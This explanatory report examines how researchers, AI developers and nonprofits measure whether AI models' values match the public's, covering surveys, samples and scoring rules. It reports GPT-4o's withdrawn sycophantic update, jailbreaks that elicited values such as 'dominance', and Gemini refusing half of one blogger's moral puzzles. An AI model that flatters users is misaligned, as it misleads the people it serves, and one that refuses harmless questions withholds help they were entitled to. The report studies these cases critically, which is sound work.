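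The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply. For example, when a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, Claude's reply might be labeled "personal agency" if it suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to learn new skills.

The system found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, but three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or fewer than about 125 conversations. These rarer values included "filial piety" and "national security". The values also varied with the task. Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when people asked about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

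The study also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, usually when a request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. A few rare groups of values, including "dominance" and "amorality", conflicted with Claude's training. In *Values in the wild*, its summary of the study, Anthropic suggests that most of these came from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules.

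Anthropic concludes that Claude is broadly living up to its aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. The weakest part of the evidence is that Claude did the labelling. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have biased the results towards its own principles, such as helpfulness. Human reviewers judged that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time, so gross errors were probably rare. But "helpfulness" would be an accurate label for almost any cooperative reply, so its place at the top of the list is weak evidence that Claude gave good advice.

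To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues recorded a user's values only when the user stated them, but they also inferred Claude's values from its choices. They found no user values in 54.9% of conversations and no Claude values in 1.4%. So when they observe that people express more diverse values than Claude, they are comparing values that they measured in different ways.

Outsiders can download the list of values and their frequencies. They can also read the instructions that the researchers gave the labelling models and try them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as the researchers did for some examples. They cannot rerun the study on the same conversations, see what the filter removed, or find out whether helpfulness would still come first if a model from another company had done the labelling. Anthropic could test this last point without releasing any conversations,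 by running an openly available model on its own computers.

Even a perfect version of the study would not measure agreement with public views, because it compares Claude only with people who used Claude.ai that week, and only on the values they stated. The method also requires many real conversations, so Anthropic cannot use it to check a model before release.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

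Claude often repeated a user's values back to them, for example by emphasizing authenticity when the user did. Anthropic says this is sometimes appropriate and sometimes "pure sycophancy" (telling people what they want to hear), and that the study does not show which cases are which.

In April 2025, two months after the week that Anthropic studied, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, because the model had become excessively sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "glazing". *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery to training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The essay is openly hostile and, by its own admission, was written in an afternoon.

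If that account is right, OpenAI had plenty of data, but the data measured the wrong thing. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it. It doesn't show whether the business plan that the model praised later failed, whether the same person would have preferred criticism by the next day, or what other people would think of the reply. Training on such ratings rewards whatever pleases people immediately, including flattery.

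The update conflicted with a rule OpenAI had already published. Under the version of the Model Spec released that February, models should give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI released that version with early results from prompts meant to test how well models followed each principle. Those prompts, whatever they covered, did not keep the update from reaching users.

The essay also blames GPT-4o, even after OpenAI withdrew the update, for a good deal of psychological harm, including suicides that the essay says chatbots encouraged. This is much harder to establish than the flattery, which OpenAI acknowledged with the withdrawal.

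The case complicates the argument for public input, because the buttons were a form of it. Millions of people could press them, and OpenAI appears to have acted on the responses, but people had no opportunity to say what they wanted from an assistant in general.

### Who decides what the rules are

Company tests mostly check models against rules, so it matters who writes the rules. To find out, Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the articles, technical reports and system cards (safety documents released with a model) that developers published for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers to ten questions, including who chose the objectives, what happens when objectives conflict, how the company recruited and trained its human raters, and whether it published their ratings.

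All the developers defined alignment in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It was often unclear who had decided on these aims, and developers rarely explained which should take priority when they conflicted. They were mostly open about how raters compared answers and how the company used the ratings in training. They said much less about who the raters were, how the company had trained them, where the prompts came from and which data it had discarded. Chalkidis also found that developers disclosed less in recent documents, particularly about who sets the objectives.

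He worked alone from documents, and he calls this a far from ideal kind of audit. A company may have a careful procedure that it has never described. Still, the gaps he found are the ones that matter most for comparing a model with the public. If a company trains a model on raters' preferences and does not say who the raters were, nobody outside the company can tell whose preferences the model learned.

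OpenAI has since filled in some of the gaps. In a March 2026 post, it said that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other departments contribute. However, OpenAI did not name a person or committee responsible for approval, and everyone in the group works for the company. The Spec also ranks instructions by authority, so that hard safety rules override what a user asks for.

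### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from almost 1,000 applicants, to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and then formed a "collective alignment" team to continue the work. Teddy Lee, a member of that team, explained its purpose at an OpenAI event in April 2024, saying he didn't think any small group could be trusted to always choose well for everyone else. He also gave commercial reasons, including better sales for models that suit local cultures and a lower risk that legislators will step in.

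One of the ten projects showed why general principles are not enough. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave the example of a rule that a model should consider both sides of a political issue. A Canadian voter who asks how the Green Party's climate policy compares with those of the New Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives is asking about at least four sides. Feng's team proposed collecting such cases and basing rules on people's judgements about them.

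OpenAI's August 2025 survey also began with cases. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people, roughly a third in the United States and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, Kenya and Japan. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. OpenAI supplied four replies to each prompt, one from GPT-4o and three that it had generated to reflect different opinions about the best response. Participants ranked the replies, explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own.

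People will endorse almost any principle that sounds agreeable. Asking them about cases avoids this, but somebody then has to work out which general rule a set of rankings implies.

#### Comparing people with the Spec

To compare the rankings with its rules, OpenAI told a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same four replies according to the Spec. It called this model the Model Spec Ranker. The 80% agreement that OpenAI reported is between the participants and this ranker. If the figure counts pairs of replies, as OpenAI's discussion of "pairwise preferences" suggests, the participants and the ranker put about one pair in five in the opposite order. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so 80% is well above chance but less impressive than it first sounds.

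OpenAI also notes that it had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the Spec. This could have inflated the agreement, because where the Spec is vague, the model may fall back on those preferences and match the participants for reasons unrelated to the rules. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the replies without seeing the Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, we could conclude little about the Spec from the original figure.

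The comparison measured agreement between participants and the company's rules, as one model interpreted them. It also left out the models people use. ChatGPT might follow those rules badly, and the GPT-4o replies in the survey came before some of OpenAI's safety training.

#### From answers to changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model examined where the participants and the ranker differed, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.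 The automated method could handle far more answers, but it depended on how the ranker applied the Spec, so a different model might have produced different amendments.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some to later work and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It distinguished clarifications, where participants agreed with the Spec's intent but its wording was loose, from changes of principle, where they wanted something different. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the survey could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation.

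Some of these reasons are good. Participants compared replies to particular prompts and did not have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI notes that they could judge erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Someone who is happy for a chatbot to write one partisan leaflet may feel differently about a million leaflets, each tailored to its reader. A company that adopted every majority preference from such a survey would be irresponsible.

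Even so, OpenAI's employees chose the prompts, interpreted the answers, drafted the amendments and decided which to accept. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not object if the company had misunderstood them. OpenAI lists this among the survey's limitations, along with doubts about whether a largely automated process can be legitimate.

Public input was also least likely to change the rules that nobody outside the company can override. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority, especially platform-level rules. The public had the most influence over defaults, which users can already override by asking for something different. Defaults still matter because many people never change them.

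OpenAI released the participants' responses on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Outsiders can use the responses to test a different ranker or to see which groups disagreed with the majority, which OpenAI left for later research, but not to reconstruct the company's internal review. If OpenAI published each rejected proposal with the reviewers' reasons, outsiders could judge whether it had set the public's views aside for safety or for convenience.

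The survey followed pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, whose early findings had led to some changes in the February 2025 Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. With CoVal, the dataset of criteria it released that year, OpenAI began scoring models directly against what participants wanted.

### Two other routes into the companies

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, went further than OpenAI's survey by training a model on rules the public had written. This let Anthropic measure the effect of those rules, and it found that they reduced bias. The exercise is now three years old and involved a much earlier generation of models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. The design remains useful because a survey alone cannot show whether following public opinion would make a model better or worse.

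The participants could not require Anthropic to adopt the principles they voted for. According to Peter and Devlin, it mostly rejected the result and used only one of these principles in its later models. Some of the others overlapped with its own constitution and may have added little, but the lower bias was a reason to adopt more than one.

In the Industry-Wide Forum, an academic lab acts as an intermediary between AI companies and the public. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025 to discuss AI agents. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The lab used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample reads briefing materials, questions experts and talks in small groups, so that the results reflect opinions people have had time to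 think about. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks but wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before acting. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses. If the sample was split evenly, each country had about 250 participants, which gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points on a yes-or-no question. That is precise enough to find broad preferences but not to describe smaller groups within India.

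The forum addresses more of the critics' objections than OpenAI's survey does. No single company wrote the materials or interpreted the discussions, and participants could learn about the subject first. But the forum did not compare their views with how any company's agents behave, so by itself it cannot show whether a model agrees with the public.

Each of the six companies could also ignore the findings, and the lab's announcement includes no promise from any of them to adopt a particular recommendation. Cohere's chief AI officer said the discussions underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, including privacy and security. That may be true, but companies can most easily accept findings that confirm what they already do. The recommendation about approval would better test whether they act on the findings, because anyone with access to the companies' agents can check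 whether the agents ask before spending a user's money.

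## Asking the public outside the companies

Six companies took part in the Industry-Wide Forum, but other projects ask the public about AI without a developer in charge. They find participants in different ways. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, an online survey and discussion with about 1,000 people around the world every two months. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people to talk to chatbots and rate the replies. On Weval, another CIP project, experts and community groups write their own tests, and the platform runs them on popular models. Anyone can play the online game DilemmaDash. Anyone could also answer the twelve moral puzzles posted by the blogger dynomight, who had answers from 1,547 readers when writing up the results.

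### Recruiting a sample

CIP finds its participants through Prolific, the paid-survey website that Patel and colleagues also used. Banks (2025) explains the method in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study that Prolific published to promote its services. Prolific groups countries into regions and divides the places among them by population, so a region with 8.5% of the world's people gets about 85 places out of 1,000. It also balances the places by country and sex where it has plenty of members. Where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place until they run out, so a region can fill its places with participants who mostly live in one country.

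Hadfield (2026) of CIP compared the samples from seven rounds with the world's population in *The Global Representativeness Index*. The index is 1 minus half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. If women make up half of a population but 70% of a sample, the shares of women and men are each off by 0.2, so the sample scores 0.8.

The Global Dialogues rounds averaged representativeness scores of 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but only 0.60 on country and 0.34 on combinations of country, gender and age. A thousand people cannot match all 2,699 of those combinations, and the best achievable score in Hadfield's simulations was 0.79, more than twice the rounds' average.

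Rural people were especially scarce. Analysts can correct for a shortage by giving more weight to the answers they have from that group, but this makes the estimates less precise. Suppose half of a population is rural, but only 100 of the 1,000 people in a sample are. Each rural answer then has to count nine times as much as each urban one, and the result is about as precise as a random sample of 360 people.

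Hadfield calculates that an average round of 1,075 people, after weighting by country, gender and age, is only as precise as a random sample of 189. Weighting alone would reduce the equivalent sample to about 350. The rest of the drop comes from respondents whom the calculation did not match to a population group, so the exact figure depends on how the matching worked. The margin of error on a yes-or-no question is therefore five to seven percentage points, compared with three for a random sample of 1,000. Weighting also cannot correct for the absence of groups with no respondents.

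Figures for single countries are much less reliable. CIP usually gives the number of countries as 70, or about 15 people in each. If 8 of the 15 Kenyans in a round wanted chatbots to refuse medical questions, the true share among Kenyans could be anywhere from roughly 28% to 78%, even if CIP had picked them at random. Hadfield counts only about 55 to 65 countries per round, which would mean slightly more people in each but barely narrow the range.

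PRISM's organisers recruited samples of at least 300 people in the UK and the US, matched to each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. They also ran smaller studies in 33 other countries, averaging about 27 people each. The 75 countries in PRISM's description are where participants were born. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews white, Western and educated.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about their attitudes to AI regulation, an average of about 2,000 per country. Matching that precision in each of 70 countries would take about 140,000 people.

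| Sample | People | Margin of error if sampling were random |
|---|---|---|
| One country in a Global Dialogues round, on average | about 15 | 25 points |
| One of PRISM's 33 smaller national samples, on average | about 27 | 19 points |
| PRISM's UK or US sample | about 300 | 6 points |
| A whole Global Dialogues round, before weighting | about 1,000 | 3 points |
| One country in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | at least 2,000 | 2 points |

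None of the three projects used a random sample. They all recruited from online panels, whose members choose to answer surveys for money. A farmer in rural Kenya who joins such a panel probably uses AI more than her neighbours do, and weighting by age or country would not reveal the difference. According to Banks, about half of the participants in early Global Dialogues used AI every day by choice. Recruiting from online panels would tend to inflate that figure.

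*How the World Lives with AI*, CIP's report on the 2025 rounds, nevertheless describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield calls the sampling "purposive", meaning that the organisers choose participants to fit a plan. CIP's claim has some support, because Global Dialogues resembles the world's population more closely than the World Values Survey does. An average wave of that survey covers only about 40 countries and scores 0.195 on combinations of country, gender and age. But the survey is the better source on any country it covers, because it interviews far more people. By the same calculation, an average wave is worth a random sample of 5,695.

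### Taking whoever comes

DilemmaDash doesn't need a panel. Visitors can answer each dilemma in about two minutes without signing up. The project records their choices but not their identities. This protects their privacy, but nobody can weight the answers without knowing the visitors' ages or locations.

More players would not solve this problem. If the game spreads mainly among philosophy students, even 100,000 answers would mostly reflect their views. This also makes it harder for DilemmaDash to track how human and AI choices change over the years. If a teacher in Texas sets the game as homework, the human average could move without anyone changing their mind.

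Open sites are also easy to flood with fake entries. Suppose 2,000 people have answered a dilemma and 60% of them chose to tell a painful truth. A script that submits 1,000 votes for lying would lower that figure to 40%. A site can limit how many entries it accepts from one connection, but checking identities properly would end the anonymity. An attacker has little to gain from DilemmaDash today, but would have more to gain if a company's reputation or a government contract depended on the results.

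Paid panels are harder to flood because each member has an account, but members can still cheat. PRISM had to discourage participants from letting a chatbot write their answers.

The answers to Dynomight's puzzles show how unusual a self-selected group can be. One puzzle concerns a rule requiring egg producers to identify male chicks before they hatch, which would add two cents to the price of an egg and spare the seven billion chicks the industry kills each year. In another, Alice considers painlessly killing her rich, terminally ill grandmother so that she can donate the inheritance and save a child's life. A larger share of readers supported the killing (12.21%) than did not support the egg rule (11.32%). Some may have been joking, and an anonymous form gives no way to tell. Dynomight calls the readers "highly distinct" from average Western adults.

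For that reason, dynomight also asked readers to predict what percentage of Western adults would agree with each statement, and asked eight AI models to do the same. The models' predictions were close to the readers' on everyday puzzles and more scattered on strange ones, such as whether an AI should try to persuade humanity to let a giant squid eat it. Gemini refused to answer half of the questions. Dynomight thought the models did well, but was comparing them with the readers' guesses. Nobody put the puzzles to a sample of Western adults, so the readers and the models could be wrong in the same way.

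### What the projects ask

A Global Dialogues session usually lasts about half an hour and takes place on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions. People type answers in one of seven languages, the platform translates them, and participants vote on one another's answers. Remesh's software uses the votes to predict how widely the group agrees with each answer and ranks the answers for the moderators. Outsiders can read the answers but cannot fully check the ranking, because the algorithm is proprietary.

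*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes an earlier process on Remesh that used "bridging", a ranking rule that favours statements with support across groups that usually disagree. Suppose two groups of equal size vote on two statements. Statement A gets 90% support in one group and 30% in the other, while statement B gets 55% in both. An ordinary vote would put A ahead, by 60% to 55%, but a bridging rule would choose B. CIP also uses bridging in Global Dialogues, so the statements near the top of its lists may not be the ones with the most support overall.

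The participants in that earlier process learned about an issue before discussing it. CIP says Global Dialogues also brings out people's considered judgments, formed after they have encountered trade-offs and disagreement. But each session lasts half an hour and covers several topics, which leaves little time for this. The Industry-Wide Forum gave participants briefing materials and let them question experts, so it more plausibly measured considered opinion.

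PRISM collected general opinions and reactions to particular replies. Participants first wrote instructions for an ideal AI, described their own values and scored the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the 21 models replied to each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

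Each rating links to an anonymised profile, so researchers can see, for example, whether older and younger people liked different replies. The models date from 2023, but what people wrote about AI behaviour is still useful.

Participants largely agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of an AI reflecting their values scored 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. Many people were therefore lukewarm about the kind of agreement that these projects try to measure, or did not want it. What people called important in the survey only weakly predicted what they valued in the conversations, though Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain this.

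#### The same word, different meanings

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the 2026 reanalysis of PRISM, shows why a list of popular values is hard to turn into a test. Most participants who asked for truthfulness used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", so it is unclear which meaning they had in mind. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, while others relied on experts or peer review.

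If someone asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a reply that gives only the majority view among economists may satisfy people who trust experts and annoy people who want to hear all sides. Both groups asked for truthfulness, so a survey that counted mentions of the word would group them together. PRISM's organisers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which left little room for sources or competing views.

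Participants disagreed more openly on some questions. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Among the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Many people attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks. A test that asks people to pick the better of two replies would miss such conditions.

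One researcher sorted all 1,500 replies, and a language model sorted them separately. A second person sorted a tenth of the replies and agreed with the researcher slightly less often than the model did. The researcher had seen the model's labels before choosing her own, which may have influenced her and made the model look more reliable than it is.

### Who writes the questions

CIP writes most of the Global Dialogues questions, but its call for partners, *Global Dialogues*, invites AI companies, governments and civil society groups to submit their own and offers to help with the wording. Outside questions keep the survey relevant to people who make decisions, but a developer could frame a question to suit its product. Publishing who submitted each question would let readers judge whether it favours the submitter.

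Questions can also be biased when no company is involved. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviews 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, alongside a pilot survey in six countries, and finds that the surveys tended to build in Western assumptions, including in how they presented ethical concepts. For example, a question about whether an AI should respect a patient's right to decide alone may puzzle people in places where families usually make medical decisions together, even when it is translated into their language.

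Weval tries to avoid this by letting people who know a setting write the tests. In *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*, CIP imagines a doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot blames a healthy patient's joint pain on malnutrition and poor sanitation, and overlooks autoimmune disease. On Weval she could describe the case and say what a good answer should include. Each test, which CIP calls a blueprint, contains prompts and scoring criteria. Weval runs it on popular models and combines the results with those from other tests.

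Similar local knowledge has been used to test models. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP worked with Factum and local civil society groups to ask models practical questions about the vote. Most of the models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. No global survey would have revealed this, because few people outside Sri Lanka know what a good answer looks like.

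The contributors who write Weval's tests are mostly specialists and organised groups, so the tests show whether models meet those groups' standards, which may differ from the public's. For example, a psychiatrist may want a chatbot to question a patient's beliefs when the patient wants reassurance. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots in India, found a similar difference. Civil society groups contributed typical questions about subjects such as tuberculosis and high-risk pregnancy, and the researchers turned the groups' advice into four criteria that non-experts could apply. The groups reported that community health workers preferred short answers, while patients and caregivers preferred longer, more reassuring ones, so a single score for the best answer would have to favour one side.

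CIP also had about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives help produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging whether a model is politically biased. It reports more than 70% consensus across the three groups on what counts as bias. This is encouraging on such a divisive subject, but people who agree that a model should treat both parties fairly may still disagree about whether a particular answer about abortion does so. Having all three groups score the same answers would test the consensus better.

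### What the projects release

CIP publishes the Global Dialogues dataset on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. More than 400 people from over 30 countries registered for a competition based on the data, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Democratizing AI*. The winning entry was a detective game meant to build understanding between cultures.

The data also let outsiders check CIP's own claims, some of which need checking. In *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, CIP says it ran six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants. *How the World Lives with AI* gives seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, and the seven rounds in Hadfield's paper add up to about 7,500. Six rounds of about 1,000 people would total about 6,000, so the review may be counting people from other projects. The review also says that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than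 their local representatives, while the report on the rounds gives 37% for a nearly identical statement. The two figures may come from different rounds, which anyone with the dataset can check.

PRISM's organisers released their code along with the data. Dynomight published the full wording of every puzzle, so anyone can try them on newer models or on a proper sample of Western adults.

DilemmaDash has promised the most but delivered the least so far. It has committed to publishing its dataset, its methods and a research paper explaining how it builds its map. Its website still describes these as commitments, and searches turn up neither the dataset nor the paper, though they could have missed an obscure release. The project says it is at an early stage, which may explain the delay. Until it publishes, its complaint about company benchmarks also applies to its own map.

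### Who pays, and who is close to the companies

In its review of 2025, CIP lists its funders as Google.org, Omidyar Network, the Future of Life Institute, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Fast Forward. Google.org is the charitable arm of Google, which makes the Gemini models. CIP does not give the amounts, so readers cannot tell how much it depends on any one funder. CIP lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI as partners, not funders.

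CIP's ties with OpenAI go back to 2023. In OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), a transcript of the event where CIP announced the competition winners, CIP's director, Divya Siddarth, calls OpenAI "our first partner" in bringing public input into model development. OpenAI's forum organised the event with CIP, and Tyna Eloundou, who leads OpenAI's collective alignment team, moderated the discussion. One of the three judges was Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who later worked on CoVal. The other two were Taiwan's former digital minister and the head of the Mozilla Foundation. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who paid for the $10,000 in prizes.

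OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to take account of the results of public assemblies CIP ran in 2023 and 2024. These ties give OpenAI easier access than most organisations have to the people who write the Global Dialogues questions, but they don't show that OpenAI controls the project or pays for it. A small non-profit that wants developers to use its findings may also hesitate to embarrass them, though CIP has published some unwelcome results, including that people trust chatbots more than the companies that build them.

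CIP says that Meta, Cohere and the UK and US government institutes that test AI have used Global Dialogues to question their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It doesn't name a model that any company changed as a result. Such an example would be better evidence of the project's influence than a longer list of partners.

Weval may face a more direct conflict of interest. CIP is working with Anthropic and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work, on tests of how well AI answers questions about law and farming in India. Those tests could easily include Claude. Anthropic may contribute useful expertise, but a developer that helps design a test can influence which failures the test covers. CIP could reduce this risk by publishing the questions and stating which Anthropic suggested.

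PRISM's twelve authors also included people who worked at Amazon's cloud business, Cohere and Meta, though researchers at Oxford led the data collection and analysis. Because the data are public, researchers with no connection to those companies can repeat the analysis.

DilemmaDash claims to be independent of the labs, but its description of its purpose doesn't name any funders. It could name them now, without waiting for the dataset.

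## Scoring AI models against people's answers

Once a project has people's and a model's answers to the same questions, someone has to choose a rule for turning them into a score, and that choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

Suppose 40% of survey respondents strongly disagree with a statement, 10% disagree, 5% agree and 45% strongly agree. Model A always answers "strongly agree", and model B gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time. One simple rule scores a model by how often it gives the public's most common answer, here "strongly agree". Model A scores 100% and model B scores 25%.

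Another rule compares the whole spread of answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used it to score models on OpinionQA, a dataset of American survey questions. For one question, the formula is:

similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (number of answers − 1)

The distance, which statisticians call the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest amount of movement that turns one spread of answers into the other. Moving everyone one step along the scale counts as 1, so moving 10% of people two steps counts as 0.2. Turning the public's answers into model A's means moving the 40% who strongly disagree three steps, the 10% who disagree two steps and the 5% who agree one step. The total is 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.05, or 1.45. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, so model A scores 1 − 1.45 ÷ 3, or 0.52.

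Model B is much closer. Moving 15% of people from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" and 20% from "strongly agree" to "agree" makes the two distributions match. That is a distance of 0.35, so model B scores 0.88.

Santurkar and colleagues chose a distance measure that accounts for the order of the answers because simpler measures don't. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that says "not at all" is as wrong as possible, but a measure of overlap alone gives both models the same score.

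Counting steps has an odd effect when the public is split. Suppose model C always answers "agree", which only 5% of people chose.

| Rule | Model A: always "strongly agree" | Model B: even spread | Model C: always "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives the most common answer | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Overlap between the two spreads, ignoring order | 45% | 65% | 5% |
| Similarity, counting steps | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

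Model C beats model A on the last rule because C's answer lies between the two camps, at most two steps from anyone's answer. Model B does best on two of the three rules, even though it could have picked its answers at random.

The best scoring rule depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs it to reproduce the full spread of people's answers. It is less clear that a chatbot should do this, because each user would then hear an opinion drawn at random. But a chatbot that always gave the most common answer would give everyone the same opinion, including the half of the public that disagrees. The makers of models A and B could each pick the rule that favors their model and report the score accurately, which is a good reason to choose the rule before running the test.

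### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The team measured each model's spread of answers by the probability it assigned to each answer letter.

They left refusals out of this spread and compared them with people's refusals separately. If a model gives a 60% probability to refusing, 20% to answer A and 20% to answer B, the similarity formula treats the model as split evenly between A and B. A model that usually refuses could therefore get a perfect similarity score, and readers would need the refusal figures to notice.

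On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful, moved them towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All the models represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. These models are several generations old, so the findings are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still influential.

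The scores are hard to interpret without a reference point. OpenAI's ada, trained only on internet text, scored 0.82 against political moderates, while the later text-davinci-003, also trained on human feedback, scored 0.71. Text-davinci-003 tended to settle on one answer, as model A does, and gave President Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Perhaps ada kept more of the variety of opinion on the internet. But a weak model that doesn't follow the question may also spread its probability across the answer letters, as model B does, and score well as a result. Publishing the score of a model that answers at random would help readers tell these two cases apart.

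Santurkar and colleagues offered the dataset to help developers and users notice gaps. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar says it is "not a benchmark that should be optimized". Matching a group's racist views more closely, for example, would also raise a model's score.

OpinionQA's score is a plain average, so each question counts equally. Other tests weight their questions, and the people who take them aren't always told. The Political Compass, an online quiz that researchers often give to models, uses 62 statements to place people on an economic axis and a social axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) estimated the quiz's weights by fitting a statistical model to its answers and scores. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the result by an average of 1.11 points on an economic statement and 0.47 on a social one.

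### Putting people and models on one scale

Similarity scores compare a model with a group. Item response theory, a family of methods from psychology and educational testing, places every person and every model on the same scale. In an exam, that scale is ability, and the methods estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

The same mathematics works for questions without right answers. Suppose a set of dilemmas asks whether people would tell a lie to help someone, and the scale runs from people who hardly ever would to people who readily would. In a common version of the theory, the probability that someone chooses to lie is:

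probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (person's position − dilemma's position)))

The dilemma's position is the point on the scale where people are equally likely to choose either option. The number *a* describes how sharply the dilemma separates people on either side of that point. For example, two dilemmas might both have *a* equal to 1, with telling a friend that you like an ugly present at −1 and lying to the police to protect the friend at 2. Someone at 0 on the scale would have a 73% chance of lying about the present and a 12% chance of lying to the police. For someone at 2, the chances would be 95% and 50%.

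In practice, nobody knows the positions in advance, so software searches for the set of positions that makes the observed choices most likely. Unlike counting matches, this method can place people who answered different dilemmas on the same scale, which would suit a game like DilemmaDash, where visitors may answer only a few. It also gives little weight to dilemmas that don't distinguish people from one another.

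Researchers place a model on the scale the same way they place a person, but the resulting position can be undefined or misleading. If the model chooses to lie in every dilemma, no finite position fits best, because moving it further along the scale always makes its choices a little more likely. A model may also answer in a pattern that no person would, such as lying to the police but never about a present. Software will still give that model a position, probably near the middle, where it will look like an ordinary person. Researchers can catch this by checking how well the position predicts the model's individual choices.

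A single scale also assumes that answers on one topic predict answers on others. Santurkar and colleagues found that even generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the assumption more directly with six cultural dimensions from a standard survey, such as individualism versus collectivism. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched little better than chance, both for survey data and for models answering as each country. A test on a few subjects is therefore weak evidence of a model's values in general.

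### Whether a model's answers are stable

All these scores assume that a model would give roughly the same answer if asked the question slightly differently. Khan and colleagues tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answers, so that a list that had started with "very important" now started with "not at all important". They also compared asking for the full text of an answer with asking only for its number.

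Neither change affects what the question means, but both often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared. Two research teams that listed the options in opposite orders could therefore find that the same model resembled different countries.

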